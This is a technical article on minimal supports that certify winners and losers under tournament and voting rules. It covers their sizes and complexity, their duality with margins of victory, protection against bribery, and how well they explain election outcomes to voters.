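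At the other extreme, a route to one rival never takes more than n + 1 votes, so a smallest support has at most (n + 1)(m − 1) votes. Some elections also reach this limit. Suppose there are three voters, p beats q, q beats r and r beats p by 3–0 each, and x gets one vote against each of them. The only route from x to q runs through p and takes 1 + 3 = 4 votes. Likewise, the only routes to r and p take 4 votes each, so the smallest support has 12 votes.

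This example follows Contet and colleagues' own construction for the upper limit, but it contradicts their description of every minimal support under this rule as a tree rooted at the winner. The support contains the cycle p, q, r and records votes from two candidates against each of the three. It must still contain a route of one or two steps from the winner to every rival.

A program can quickly check whether a given support contains all these routes, but choosing the routes that share votes best is NP-complete. The proof again uses the set cover problem, this time with a two-voter election in which the winner x faces one candidate for each of q sets and one for each of p elements.

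Candidate x gets both votes against every set's candidate and none against any element's candidate. A set's candidate gets one vote against each element in the set and none against the others. Set candidates tie with one another. Therefore, x can reach an element only through a set that contains it, using both of x's votes against that set and the set's one vote against the element.

Each set that x uses in this way requires two recorded votes. Every other candidate requires one, because x can reach it through one of the chosen sets. A support that uses k sets therefore contains p + q + k votes, so finding the smallest support also finds the smallest cover. With 100 elements and 30 sets, for example, a smallest support of 137 votes would mean that the smallest cover has seven sets.

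In these elections, using every set gives a support with p + 2q votes, which is less than twice the minimum, so an approximate answer is easy to find. The proof therefore shows that the exact minimum is hard to find, but it doesn't rule out quickly finding a support that is not much larger. With a single voter, the rule is the ordinary uncovered set, and breadth-first search solves the problem.

### Why classifiers are harder to explain

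Finding a smallest abductive explanation is believed to be harder than any problem in NP when there is no restriction on the classifier. Contet and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Liberatore that the problem is then hard for the class Σ₂ᵖ. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which studies classifiers that can decline to answer, explains that the search has to consider all possible explanations to find one with the fewest features.

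This class contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every possible case?" Here the choice is a set of features, and the cases are the possible combinations of values for the other features. Even checking one proposed explanation can be hard, because fifty yes-or-no features left open have about a quadrillion combinations.

The six tournament rules avoid this because only the worst completion for each rival needs checking. Under Copeland, for instance, this is the completion where x loses all its open comparisons and the rival wins all of its own. Checking a support is therefore easy, and only finding a smallest one could still be hard. For five of the rules, a smallest support can be constructed directly. For the weighted uncovered set, no such construction is known, and the problem is NP-complete rather than Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

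### Supports for losing candidates

A destructive minimal support guarantees that a candidate loses. Contet and colleagues find that these supports tend to be smaller and are generally easier to compute than those for winners.

Under Copeland or Borda, a below-average score is enough to prove that a candidate lost, since somebody must score at least the average. Under Copeland, m/2 defeats, rounded up, prove that a score is below average, which is why any three of a's defeats were enough in T. Under Borda, just over half of the n(m − 1) votes a candidate could receive must go against it, so eight votes against c or d are enough in W. If the loser's score is average or better, the support must also show that another candidate scored higher. It then needs at most m results for Copeland and at most n(m − 1) + 1 votes for Borda. Contet and colleagues conjecture that the smallest such support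 can be found in polynomial time under both rules.

For the uncovered set, a minimal support for a candidate's loss always contains m − 1 pairwise results. One is a win by some candidate y over the loser. For each of the other m − 2 candidates, the support contains either y's win over that candidate or the loser's failure to beat that candidate.

In the weighted version, one fixed candidate usually has to weighted-cover the loser in every completion, which takes n(m − 2) votes plus a majority. For d in W, that would be 13 votes. But d lost 5–0 to a and 3–2 to both b and c, and the 11 votes against d in those losses are enough. If b beats c, then b weighted-covers d, and otherwise c does, so the smallest support does not always identify who covers the loser. Contet and colleagues show how to find a smallest support for a loser in polynomial time, although the corresponding problem for winners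 is NP-complete.

The top cycle is an exception to the general pattern, because proving that a candidate lost can take more results than proving that one won. To prove a loss, the support must show that some group of candidates, not including the loser, all beat everyone outside the group. If the group has k of the m candidates, this takes k(m − k) results. For example, suppose twenty candidates form two groups of ten, each with internal cycles, and everyone in one group beats everyone in the other. Proving that a candidate lost then takes 100 results, while proving that one won takes only 19.

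### Finding a winner and certifying one

A smallest support contains the fewest results that can certify a winner we already know. Finding a winner is a different problem, because we have to choose comparisons before we know their results. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey 2016; later version with Maiti, 2024) gives the example of choosing the best drugs for a disease, where each comparison may require laboratory experiments and clinical trials.

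Dey proves that, in the worst case, finding all the Copeland winners requires checking all m(m − 1)/2 results. Suppose that m is odd and every candidate has (m − 1)/2 wins. All of them are then Copeland winners, but reversing one result would remove the candidate who loses that win from the set of winners. If a method leaves any result unchecked, it cannot rule out such a reversal.

Finding all the winners under the top cycle can require checking about m²/4 comparisons among m candidates. Suppose the candidates form two equal groups, each linked by an internal cycle, and one group has won every comparison checked so far between the two. A single win for the other group would put every candidate in the top cycle, so a method must check all the comparisons between the groups. Dey proves a bound of the same order for the uncovered set.

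Contet and colleagues contrast this quadratic growth with the m − 1 results in a minimal support. But Dey's bounds are for finding every winner, while a support certifies only one. The gap is smaller, and may disappear, for finding only one winner.

A knockout competition among m candidates finds a member of the top cycle with m − 1 comparisons. Every eliminated candidate lost to someone who either became champion or lost to someone else later, so the champion reaches every other candidate through a chain of wins. The matches played form a minimal support, so finding a top cycle winner takes no more results than certifying one.

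A knockout also leaves only one possible Condorcet winner, since every other candidate has lost a comparison. The champion must then face everyone it has not yet played. In a balanced knockout among m candidates, it has already played about log₂ m opponents, and the worst-case total is 2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2 comparisons. With 101 candidates that is 194 comparisons, while certifying the winner takes 100.

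The uncovered set is harder because the chains can have at most two steps. Arora and Kumar (2026), in *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, report that finding one member takes at least on the order of m^(4/3) comparisons and at most on the order of m^1.5, and that the exact rate is still unknown. For Copeland, finding even one winner takes on the order of m² comparisons. Certifying a Copeland winner takes far fewer if it has few defeats, but almost as many if everyone is tied.

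### Sizes rule by rule

The table assumes at least three candidates. In the maximin row, t and k have the meanings given above.

| Rule | Size of a smallest support | Range of possible sizes | Steps to find one | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle, uncovered set | m − 1 | always m − 1 | order m² | f in T: 5 |
| Copeland | m − 1 for a Condorcet winner, otherwise (m − 1)(m − 1 − s) | m − 1 to (m − 1)⌊(m − 1)/2⌋ | order m² | f in T: 5 |
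| Maximin | n(m − 1) − tk | ⌈n/2⌉(m − 1) to n(m − 1) | order m² log n | a in W: 9 |
| Borda | corrected formula above | ⌈n(m − 1)²/m⌉ to (m − 1)⌊n(m − 1)/2⌋ | order m² log n | a in W: 13 |
| Weighted uncovered set | no formula known | n + m − 2 to (n + 1)(m − 1) | NP-complete | a in W: 7 |

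## How margins and minimal supports are related

We can infer little about a winner's margin from the size of its smallest support. In example T, c and f both need five results to guarantee a place in the uncovered set, but c's margin is 1 and f's is 2. But the full list of a winner's minimal supports determines its margin, and the full list of its destructive reversal sets determines its minimal supports.

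### How each determines the other

The connection comes from research on classifiers, which pairs abductive explanations, such as minimal supports, with contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts whose change can alter the outcome.

The classifier described earlier, which predicts whether someone will read or skip a text, illustrates how abductive and contrastive explanations are related. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, the prediction "read" has two abductive explanations. One is the length and the thread, and the other is the length and the author. The prediction also has two contrastive explanations. One is the length alone, because the classifier predicts "skip" for any long text. The other is the thread and the author together, because the classifier also predicts "skip" for a short text by an unknown author in an old thread. Each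 contrastive explanation contains at least one fact from each abductive explanation.

Ignatiev and colleagues use a theorem from Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults to prove that the abductive explanations are always exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one fact from every contrastive explanation. The same is true with the two kinds swapped.

A pairwise result can only be changed by reversing it. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) gives the matching definition of a contrastive explanation for facts that are either true or false. It is a set of facts such that the outcome would be different if all of them were false, and no smaller part of the set has this property. In a tournament, a contrastive explanation of a win is therefore a destructive reversal set that contains no smaller destructive reversal set.

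In a tournament, a set S of actual results guarantees a candidate's win exactly when it contains at least one result from every destructive reversal set. If S shares no result with some destructive reversal set, reversing that set makes the candidate lose while leaving S unchanged, so S does not guarantee the win. Conversely, if S does not guarantee the win, the candidate loses in some tournament that agrees with S. The results that differ between that tournament and the actual one form a destructive reversal set, and none of them is in S.

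Conversely, suppose a set R contains at least one result from every minimal support. Then the results outside R include no support, so they do not guarantee the win, and R must contain a destructive reversal set. The margin is therefore the size of the smallest set that contains at least one result from every minimal support. If reversals have different weights, the margin is the lowest total weight of such a set.

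In T, every support for f's place in the uncovered set contains f's win over e or b's win over e, because otherwise e would have no recorded defeat. No single result is in all of f's supports, so f's margin is 2.

| Candidate | Margin | Size of each support | Number of minimal supports | Results in every support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| c | 1 | 5 | 8 | c over f, f over d |
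| e | 1 | 5 | 6 | e over c, e over d, c over f |
| d | 1 | 5 | 3 | d over b, d over c, b over e, c over f |

For each candidate, the last column lists exactly the reversals that remove that candidate on their own. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that if a contrastive explanation consists of a single fact, every abductive explanation must include that fact.

The margin is therefore also the smallest number of results that, if disputed, can leave us unable to justify the win. If a winner has a margin of M and only M − 1 results are disputed, at least one support uses none of them. Whichever single result in T is disputed, we can still prove that f is in the uncovered set, but we cannot prove this for c if its win over f is disputed.

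Contrastive explanations are often shorter than abductive ones. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all explanations of both kinds for classifiers trained on six public datasets. Depending on the dataset, contrastive explanations contained 1.4 to 3.6 features on average, and abductive ones 1.9 to 7.5. The same pattern holds for tournament winners, since a margin is at most m/2 under the rules for unweighted tournaments described earlier, while a support needs at least m − 1 results.

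The same argument works for rules that use vote counts if we treat each voter's preference between each pair of candidates as a separate fact. In example W, a's smallest support in the weighted uncovered set has seven votes: five for a over d, one for d over b and one for d over c. The smallest change that removes a from the set reverses three votes in b's favour: one for a over b and both votes for d over b. The support uses one of the two votes for d over b and the change reverses both, so the two must share a vote.

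Despite this relationship, one quantity can be hard to compute from the other, because there may be exponentially many supports. For example, when a candidate must reach every other candidate within four steps to win, breadth-first search quickly finds a support of m − 1 results, but computing the candidate's margin is NP-hard.

Brill and colleagues observe that an algorithm for margins can still test whether a set of results guarantees a win. We fill in the missing results arbitrarily and weight the known results so heavily that the algorithm reverses one only if it has to. The candidate is a necessary winner if it wins in the completed tournament and cannot be made to lose without reversing a known result.

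### Why support sizes do not rank the winners

Under the top cycle and the uncovered set, every minimal support contains one defeat for each of the m − 1 rivals, so its size is always m − 1. The margin instead depends on the smallest reversal set.

Contet and colleagues state that under each of the top cycle, the uncovered set, Copeland and Borda, all winners have smallest supports of the same size. They conclude that support size cannot refine the set of winners as margins do. The claim about equal sizes is correct for the top cycle, the uncovered set and Copeland. Under Copeland, the size depends only on the winner's score, which all winners share.

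The claim is wrong for Borda because of the error in the published formula. In the earlier example where x and y tied with seven points each, x's smallest support has seven votes and y's has eight, but both have a margin of 1 because moving one vote from either to the other breaks the tie. Using support size to break ties would favour the candidate whose votes are spread more evenly over its opponents. This might be a reasonable preference, but it has nothing to do with how secure the win is.

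Contet and colleagues do not make the claim for maximin, where it would fail too, as the three ballots behind T showed.

### Supports that share no results

Several supports are more convincing together if no two of them share a result, because one mistake can then make at most one of them fail. The number of such supports never exceeds the margin, because a destructive reversal set must contain a different result from each of them.

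Under the top cycle, the two numbers are equal. This result does not appear to have been published for tournaments, but it follows from a theorem Edmonds published in 1973. *Basic Packing of Arborescences* (Durand de Gevigney, Nguyen and Szigeti, 2012) states the theorem for networks of one-way links. A network contains k trees that all start at a chosen point r, reach every other point and share no links, exactly when at least k links enter every nonempty group of points that excludes r.

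A minimal support for a top-cycle winner x is a tree of this kind that starts at x. For any group that excludes x, the links entering it are wins by outsiders over its members. If we reverse all these wins, everyone in the group beats everyone outside it, so x is no longer in the top cycle. The margin is the smallest number of such wins across all groups that exclude x, so by Edmonds's theorem it is also the size of the largest collection of minimal supports, no two of which share a result.

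Candidate f has a top-cycle margin of 2, and these two supports have no result in common:

- f beats e; e beats a, c and d; and c beats b.
- f beats a, b and d; b beats e; and d beats c.

Together they prove that f's margin is at least 2. The two defeats of e prove that the margin is at most 2, because reversing them removes f from the winners. Anyone can check both bounds without computing a minimum cut. In general, proving this way that a margin is at least M requires M(m − 1) results, which is ten of the fifteen results in T.

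*Supermodularity in Unweighted Graph Optimization I* (2016) mentions Lovász's short proof of Edmonds's theorem, which also shows how to find the trees. We build the first tree one link at a time, making sure that at least k − 1 unused links still enter every group that excludes r. Such a group is critical if exactly k − 1 unused links enter it, so the next link we add must not enter a critical group.

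To find a safe link, we take the smallest critical group that the tree does not yet fully cover. At least k links enter the uncovered part, since the tree has used none of them, but only k − 1 enter the whole group. So at least one link runs from a covered point in the group to an uncovered one, and we add it to the tree. If this link entered another critical group, the overlap of the two groups would be a smaller critical group that the tree does not fully cover, contradicting our choice of the smallest one. If the tree already covers every critical group, any link from a covered point to an uncovered one is safe. Once the first tree is complete, we repeat this with the remaining links to find the other k − 1 trees.

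The equality fails for the uncovered set. Candidate f has a margin of 2 there too, but any two of its supports share a result, because each must contain at least two of the same three wins, those over b, d and e. With only the win over b, f could not reach d in two steps; with only the win over d, it could not reach e; and with only the win over e, it could not reach b.

The gap between a winner's margin and the largest number of its supports that share no results can become arbitrarily large. Suppose we start with a large tournament decided by coin tosses and add a candidate x who beats everyone, for a total of m candidates. Every rival has about m/2 defeats, so x's margin in the uncovered set is about m/2. But each support must contain x's wins over a group of rivals such that every other rival loses to at least one of them, and that group needs at least on the order of log m members. Since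 x has only m − 1 wins, it has at most on the order of m/log m supports that share no results.

### Guaranteeing that a candidate loses

The same reasoning applies when a candidate loses. The abductive explanations are then the destructive minimal supports, which guarantee the loss. The contrastive explanations are the minimal constructive reversal sets, the minimal sets of results whose reversal would make the candidate win. A loser's distance from winning is the size of the smallest set of results that includes at least one from every destructive minimal support.

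Candidate b in T has only two destructive minimal supports for its absence from the uncovered set. One, given earlier, consists of f's wins over a, b, d and e and c's win over b. The other replaces f's win over d with d's win over b. With either support, f beats b and every candidate b could beat, whatever the other results are.

The two supports share four results, which are f's wins over a, b and e and c's win over b. Reversing any one of these puts b in the uncovered set, because b then reaches f in at most two steps. The only other minimal constructive reversal set consists of the two results that differ between the supports, d's win over b and f's win over d. Reversing both lets b reach f through d. One reversal is therefore enough to make b win, even though guaranteeing that b loses requires five results.

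Ignatiev and colleagues note that the duality does not hold when a contrastive question names a particular alternative outcome. In W, moving two votes is enough to stop a from being the Borda winner, but four must move for d to win. A set of votes that blocks every way of making d win guarantees that d loses, but not that a wins.

In their 2026 paper on losing candidates, Contet and colleagues give an exact test for necessary losers under each of six rules. For the top cycle, the test is whether some group that excludes the candidate has recorded wins over everyone outside the group.

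Duality explains why supports for a top-cycle loss can be so large. In the earlier example, every candidate in one group of ten beat every candidate in the other, and it took all 100 results between the groups to guarantee that a candidate in the losing group lost. Reversing any one of those results would have put all twenty candidates in the top cycle, so a support must include all 100. If the candidates form more than two groups, there may be several places to draw the boundary between those above and those below. Contet and colleagues show that the boundary with the fewest results across it is always directly below the top cycle or directly above the losing candidate's own group.

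The Borda test comes from a paper that Schwartz published in 1966 about teams that can no longer win a league. A candidate is a necessary loser exactly when some group of its rivals has a lowest possible average score above the candidate's own highest possible score. For a group of k rivals, the lowest possible average is

n(k − 1)/2 + (votes recorded for the group's members over outsiders)/k.

The first term reflects the votes that members must win from one another. Suppose a team can finish with at most ten wins, while two rivals already have ten each and still have to play each other. Neither rival is certain to get an eleventh win, but one of them must, so the rivals will average at least 10.5 wins and the team cannot finish first.

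For maximin, let t be the highest score that a losing candidate could still reach. For that candidate to win, every rival must get at most t votes in some comparison. If t is below n/2, where n is the number of voters, only one of the two candidates in a comparison can get at most t votes. The losing candidate can therefore win exactly when we can assign each rival a different comparison in which it gets at most t votes.

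By Hall's theorem on matchings, this is impossible exactly when some group of rivals has fewer usable comparisons than members. The simplest such group is one rival with more than t recorded votes against everyone. In W, for example, a's five votes over d limit d to a score of zero, so adding one vote for a over b and one for a over c guarantees that d loses, using seven votes in total. The group can also be two rivals who each have more than t votes against everyone except each other, because the comparison between them can limit the score of only one.

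A similar test applies to the weighted uncovered set. The group can again be two rivals, like b and c in the earlier guarantee that d loses. The table compares how hard it is to compute the smallest number of votes each task needs under this rule.

| Weighted uncovered set | Fewest votes that change the outcome | Fewest votes that guarantee the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate who wins | polynomial | NP-complete |
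| Candidate who loses | NP-complete | polynomial |

Both hard tasks require a route from one candidate to every rival, so they are covering problems. In the two easy tasks, an algorithm can try each possible rival in turn, or each pair of rivals when either might cover the candidate.

### Protecting a winner from bribery

If a defender protects every result in a support, the candidate wins even if an attacker controls all the other results. A defender who knows that the attacker can reverse only a few results may not need to protect a whole support. Protecting at least one result in every destructive reversal set that the attacker could carry out is enough.

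For f and c in the uncovered set of T, the numbers are as follows.

| Results the attacker can reverse | Results to protect for f | Results to protect for c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 or more | 5 | 5 |

A candidate needs protection once the attacker can make as many reversals as the candidate's margin. As the attacker can make more reversals, the number of protected results rises to the size of the candidate's smallest support. Against two or three reversals, the defender can protect f's wins over b, d and e, and e's win over c. These are four of the five results in the first support given for f. The fifth, f's win over a, does not need protection yet because cutting f off from a takes four reversals.

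Chen, Sunny and colleagues (2020) study the corresponding problem for ballots in *Computational Complexity Characterization of Protecting Elections from Bribery*. A defender with a limited budget pays some voters, or isolates them from bribers, so that they report their true rankings. An attacker with a separate budget then bribes some of the remaining voters and rewrites their ballots. They ask whether the defender can choose which voters to protect so that no attack within the attacker's budget succeeds.

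In general, this problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, like the problem of finding a smallest abductive explanation, because the defender's choice has to work against every attack within the attacker's budget. The bribery problem is in NP because listing the ballots to change, and how to change them, is enough to show that an attack works.

Even with two candidates, protection can be Σ₂ᵖ-complete if voters have different weights and prices. The attacker has to buy enough voting weight to overturn the result without exceeding the budget. This is the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. The defender moves first and puts some items out of reach. Researchers had already shown that this two-stage version is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

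The problem can be just as hard without weights or prices if there are many candidates and each voter approves four of them. In Chen and colleagues' proof, the attacker wants a particular candidate to win and can bribe q voters. That candidate can gain at most one point from each bribed voter, so the attack has to take at least one point from each of 3q rivals and several from the leader. Each bribed voter can take points from at most three of these rivals, so the attack works only if the bribed voters' approvals divide the rivals into groups of three without overlap. The defender tries to protect voters so that no such division is left.

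| Election | Attacker wants the winner to lose | Attacker wants a chosen candidate to win |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of candidates, weighted voters, different prices | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Fixed number, weighted voters, equal prices | polynomial | coNP-hard |
| Fixed number, no weights, separate prices for bribing and protecting | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed number, no weights, each voter costs the same to bribe as to protect | polynomial | polynomial |
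| Any number, four or more approvals per voter, no weights or prices | open | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The polynomial cases depend on the attacker and the defender wanting the same voters. Suppose the attacker only wants the winner to lose and every voter costs the same. Among voters with the same ranking, the heaviest are the most useful both to bribe and to protect. The defender therefore only has to choose how many voters to protect from each ranking, and with a fixed number of candidates an algorithm can try every combination. If bribing and protecting have different prices, a voter who is cheap to bribe may be expensive to protect, and the defender's choice becomes a knapsack problem.

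The coNP-hard entry means the problem is at least as hard as any whose "no" answers are easy to check. The problem remains coNP-hard even if the defender has no money, because the attacker's own problem is then already NP-hard under most scoring rules. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, give a simple condition that determines, for each scoring rule, whether bribing weighted voters is NP-complete or takes polynomial time.

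Chen and colleagues do not study tournaments, and they leave protection under Borda and Copeland to future work. The results on k-kings suggest that partial protection could be harder to plan than complete protection. When k is four or more, breadth-first search quickly finds m − 1 results that, if protected, keep a winner safe from any attack on the others. But it is NP-hard to decide whether the winner's margin is larger than a given number of reversals, and therefore whether the winner even needs protection against an attacker who can make that many.

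## Whether minimal supports explain a result to voters

A minimal support proves that a candidate won, but voters can accept a proof without understanding the result. Contet and colleagues want supports to help voters understand it too. They argue that tournament rules will stay confined to small, low-stakes elections until voters find them easier to follow.

They judge explanations by four criteria from the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 account of conversation. Quantity means giving enough information and no more. Quality means saying only what is true and supported by evidence. Relation means being relevant, and manner means being brief, orderly and unambiguous.

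A minimal support does well on the first three because all its results are real, together they guarantee the win, and none is superfluous. Contet and colleagues choose the smallest supports to satisfy manner, but they admit two weaknesses. A support is an unordered collection of results, so it shows little of how the rule works, and its formal notation suits computers and experts better than voters. They address both by turning the support into text.

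### Turning a support into text

In example T, one support for f's place in the uncovered set consists of f's wins over a, b, d and e, together with e's win over c. Following Contet and colleagues' template, the explanation reads:

Candidate f is in the uncovered set because

- a does not cover f, since f beats a;
- b does not cover f, since f beats b;
- c does not cover f, since f beats e and e beats c;
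- d does not cover f, since f beats d;
- e does not cover f, since f beats e.

Each rival has one line, which follows one path in the tree. The only definition the reader needs is that a candidate covers f by beating both f and everyone f beats.

The template explanation for the top cycle starts from the assumption that the winner, f, is outside it. Everyone in the top cycle beats everyone outside it, so a, b, d and e would also be outside, because they lose to f. So would c, because it loses to e. The top cycle would then be empty, which is impossible.

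For rules based on scores, the text gives a minimum score for the winner and a maximum score for each rival. In example W, the text for the smallest maximin support is a single sentence: at least three of the five voters prefer a to each rival, so a scores at least three and no rival can score more than two.

The smallest support does not always give the simplest explanation. For a's place in the weighted uncovered set of W, the explanation from the seven-vote support has to include why neither b nor c can match a's result against d. Another minimal support has nine votes, but its explanation is only that a majority prefers a to each rival. In their paper on losing candidates, Contet and colleagues acknowledge that they use size as a stand-in for simplicity and that other measures may suit some applications better.

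### Proving a result and justifying the rule

An explanation of an election may prove that the announced candidate won, show how the rule produced that result, or give a reason for using the rule. A minimal support proves that the candidate won, if the recorded results are correct. It also partly shows how the rule produced the result, because the list for f shows how f meets the condition for winning. But it does not show why a and b failed to meet that condition, or how to find all the winners.

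A support gives no reason for using the rule. Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, discuss an example that shows why this matters, an election with 101 voters and nine candidates. Candidate w beats every other candidate by 51 votes to 50, so w's eight wins are a minimal support under Copeland, the top cycle and the uncovered set. The table shows how many voters put w and another candidate, a, in each position.

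| Position | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| w | 0 | 30 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 19 |

Nobody ranks w first and 19 voters rank w last, while everyone ranks a in the top five. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn used elections like this to argue against always electing the Condorcet winner. A voter who agrees with Fishburn can accept all eight results in the support and still think that a should have won.

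### Arguments from axioms

Cailloux and Endriss try to justify the outcome itself by using axioms, which are general principles that a good voting rule should satisfy. In their example, two voters rank a-b-c and one ranks c-b-a. They imagine a computer system that asks a user to agree to three steps:

- If only one of the a-b-c voters took part, a should win.
- If only the other two took part, their opposite rankings should produce a three-way tie.
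- When all three vote, the first voter should break the tie, so a should win.

The last step uses an axiom called reinforcement. It requires that if two separate groups of voters would choose overlapping sets of winners, the candidates in the overlap win when the groups vote together.

The argument leads to the Borda winner without mentioning the Borda rule. A minimal support for the same result would be that two voters prefer a to b and two prefer a to c, so a has at least four points and neither rival can have more than four. This explanation is shorter, but it convinces only someone who already accepts the Borda rule.

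Cailloux and Endriss give an algorithm that produces such an argument for the Borda outcome of any election. Their framework can also defend other outcomes. In the three-voter election, b wins under the veto rule, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places. A user could ask the system to argue for b instead. Contet and colleagues see this as a limitation, since good reasons for an outcome may not show how the election produced it.

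In *Explainable Voting*, Peters, Procaccia and colleagues argue that voters can use an explanation that retraces a rule's calculation to check that officials applied the rule correctly, but are unlikely to gain confidence in the quality of the decision. The same criticism applies to minimal supports. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Explainable Voting* (2020) says that someone who wants a particular set of axioms to decide the election will naturally prefer an explanation based on those axioms.

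Arguments from axioms can be long. Peters and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to explain a Borda outcome is at most proportional to m², where m is the number of candidates. The Borda winner depends only on the majority margins of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Any table of margins can be built, up to a common multiple, from small elections with obvious outcomes, and the number needed is at most a fixed multiple of the number of pairs. The explanation consists of the outcomes of these small elections, combined using the reinforcement axiom.

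With these axioms, no method can explain results in far fewer steps. If an argument uses fewer small elections than there are pairs of candidates, another voting rule usually agrees with every step but gives a different result in the actual election, so the steps don't prove the result. Peters and colleagues show that this holds for almost every set of ballots when the number of voters is large. For plurality and approval voting, the number of steps grows only in proportion to m.

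The number of voters affects the length of an explanation much less than the number of candidates does. Peters and colleagues explain an election with eight voters in three stages, and their explanation of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with more than 3,000 voters, is barely longer. They consider this length reasonable for choosing between a few restaurants or films, but not for choosing which of several hundred charities should receive a food donation. With 200 candidates, a minimal support for the uncovered set needs only 199 of the 19,900 pairwise results. Minimal supports have no such advantage under Borda, where a support may also have to give a number of vote counts proportional to m².

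Later work extends the approach beyond Borda. *Explainability in Social Choice* (Endriss, 2024) describes a justification as a set of axioms that the user accepts, together with a minimal set of applications of those axioms that forces the outcome. This second set is minimal in the same sense as a minimal support, but it consists of applications of axioms instead of pairwise results. A program finds it by assuming a different outcome and looking for a minimal set of applications that contradicts this assumption.

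There are far too many possible applications to list, so the program has to find relevant ones. The method in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (2022) searches outwards from the actual ballots to other elections that the axioms connect to them. It is fast enough for some decisions of practical interest.

A minimal set of applications still does not show how the applications fit together. Boixel, Endriss and de Haan, in *A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes*, arrange them in a tree. In their example, two of three committee members want to hold a song contest on Earth and the third prefers the planet Kepler-452b. The tree starts from the assumption that Earth is not the sole winner, then branches on what the third member and one of the others would choose if only those two voted. If they would choose Earth,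 reinforcement makes Earth the sole winner when all three vote. Otherwise, equal treatment of voters and planets requires a tie, which the remaining member breaks in favour of Earth. Both branches contradict the assumption.

### Reasons drawn from the ballots

Another approach is to give voters facts about the ballots that favour the winner. Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, tested this on people. Their program considers six statistics:

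- first places;
- last places;
- the Borda score;
- the Bucklin score;
- wins in pairwise comparisons;
- the most votes against the candidate in any one comparison.

It presents up to three on which the winner did best, starting with those where the winner's advantage was greatest.

The researchers compared these reasons with reasons written by people. For each of six elections, 15 online workers suggested three reasons why the winner deserved to win, and 20 others picked the most convincing.

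The main experiment had 465 participants, recruited in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw a table of 29 voters' rankings of three brands of cereal and played the part of one voter. A participant's bonus depended on how highly that voter ranked the winner, which was always the voter's second or third choice. The announcement named the winner but not the voting rule. With it, 158 participants received no explanation, 154 received the program's reasons and 153 received the workers' reasons. Participants then rated their satisfaction and whether the winner was rightfully elected, on a scale from 1 to 5.

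Both kinds of explanation raised the average ratings, by 13 to 22 percent of the gap between the average without an explanation and a perfect score of 5. The increase was larger among participants whose last choice had won. The program's reasons also significantly reduced the share who thought another brand should have won, while the workers' reasons did not.

These findings fit research on procedural justice, which Contet and colleagues cite in their paper on losing candidates. According to this research, people are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if they think the process was fair. The experiment measured how acceptable participants found the outcome, but it could not test whether they understood how the winner was chosen, because they did not know the voting rule.

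The difference matters because plausible reasons can support more than one winner. The experiment showed two sets of ballots twice each, with a different winner each time. For each set, one winner had the most first places and the other did best on the remaining five statistics. Explanations made little difference for the winners with the most first places and helped most for the other two, whose victories were less obvious. Some of the reasons that workers found most convincing relied on statistics on which another brand did better.

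Contet and colleagues object that such reasons do not guarantee the result. This objection is much weaker when the statistic is the one the rule uses. Under Borda, for example, a list of all the scores proves who won if the totals are correct.

### Prices for committees

When an election fills several seats, voters may want to know how well the result represents them. In *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026) explain such results with imaginary prices. Each elected candidate costs one unit, and voters pay only for elected candidates they approve. The supporters of an unelected candidate may have at most one unit left between them. A voter's budget, which is the amount spent plus the amount left over, represents that voter's influence on the result.

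Suppose six voters elect a committee of three. Four approve p, q and s, and the other two approve only r. If p, q and r are elected, the four can each pay a quarter for p and a quarter for q, and the other two can each pay half for r, so everyone has a budget of one half. If p, q and s are elected instead, the four must pay three quarters each on average, while r's two supporters can have at most one half each on average. No set of prices can give everyone equal influence in that case, which shows that r's supporters are underrepresented.

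There are usually many possible sets of prices. Boehmer and colleagues propose Continuous Phragmén, a method in which voters gradually receive money and spend it on elected candidates they approve. It satisfies all but one of the axioms they consider, and they prove that no method can satisfy that axiom together with three of the others. In their experiments, committees that failed a standard test of proportionality tended to leave some voters with low budgets.

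Prices can be calculated for any committee, even if nobody knows how it was chosen. They can therefore reveal unequal influence, but they do not prove that officials applied a particular rule correctly.

### Objections to minimal supports

A winner may have many equally small supports, and choosing one can seem arbitrary. Even with Contet and colleagues' preference for short paths, two supports remain for f's membership in the uncovered set of T. One uses e's win over c, and the other uses d's win over c. Both are valid proofs, but someone who reads only the first may think that e's win mattered more than d's. An explanation can avoid this by mentioning both wins, though the proof needs only one. Organisers should also decide how to choose a support before the election, so that they cannot pick the most flattering one afterwards.

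People also often ask why one candidate won rather than another. The philosopher Peter Lipton examined this kind of question in a 1990 paper on contrastive explanation. The list for f includes f's win over b, but this shows only that b does not cover f. If the other results had been different, b could have been in the uncovered set too.

In this case, adding c's win over b completes the answer, because the six results then include one of the supports for b's loss. Contet and colleagues cite Lipton to make a different point, that explaining why each of the other candidates lost does not necessarily explain why the winner won.

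A more serious problem is that a support may not show how close the result was. Suppose there are 1,001 voters and x is the Condorcet winner. The smallest maximin support contains 501 votes for x against each rival, whether x won every comparison by 501 to 500 or by 1,001 to 0, so voters would get the same explanation in both cases. The best remedy is to publish the margin of victory next to the support.

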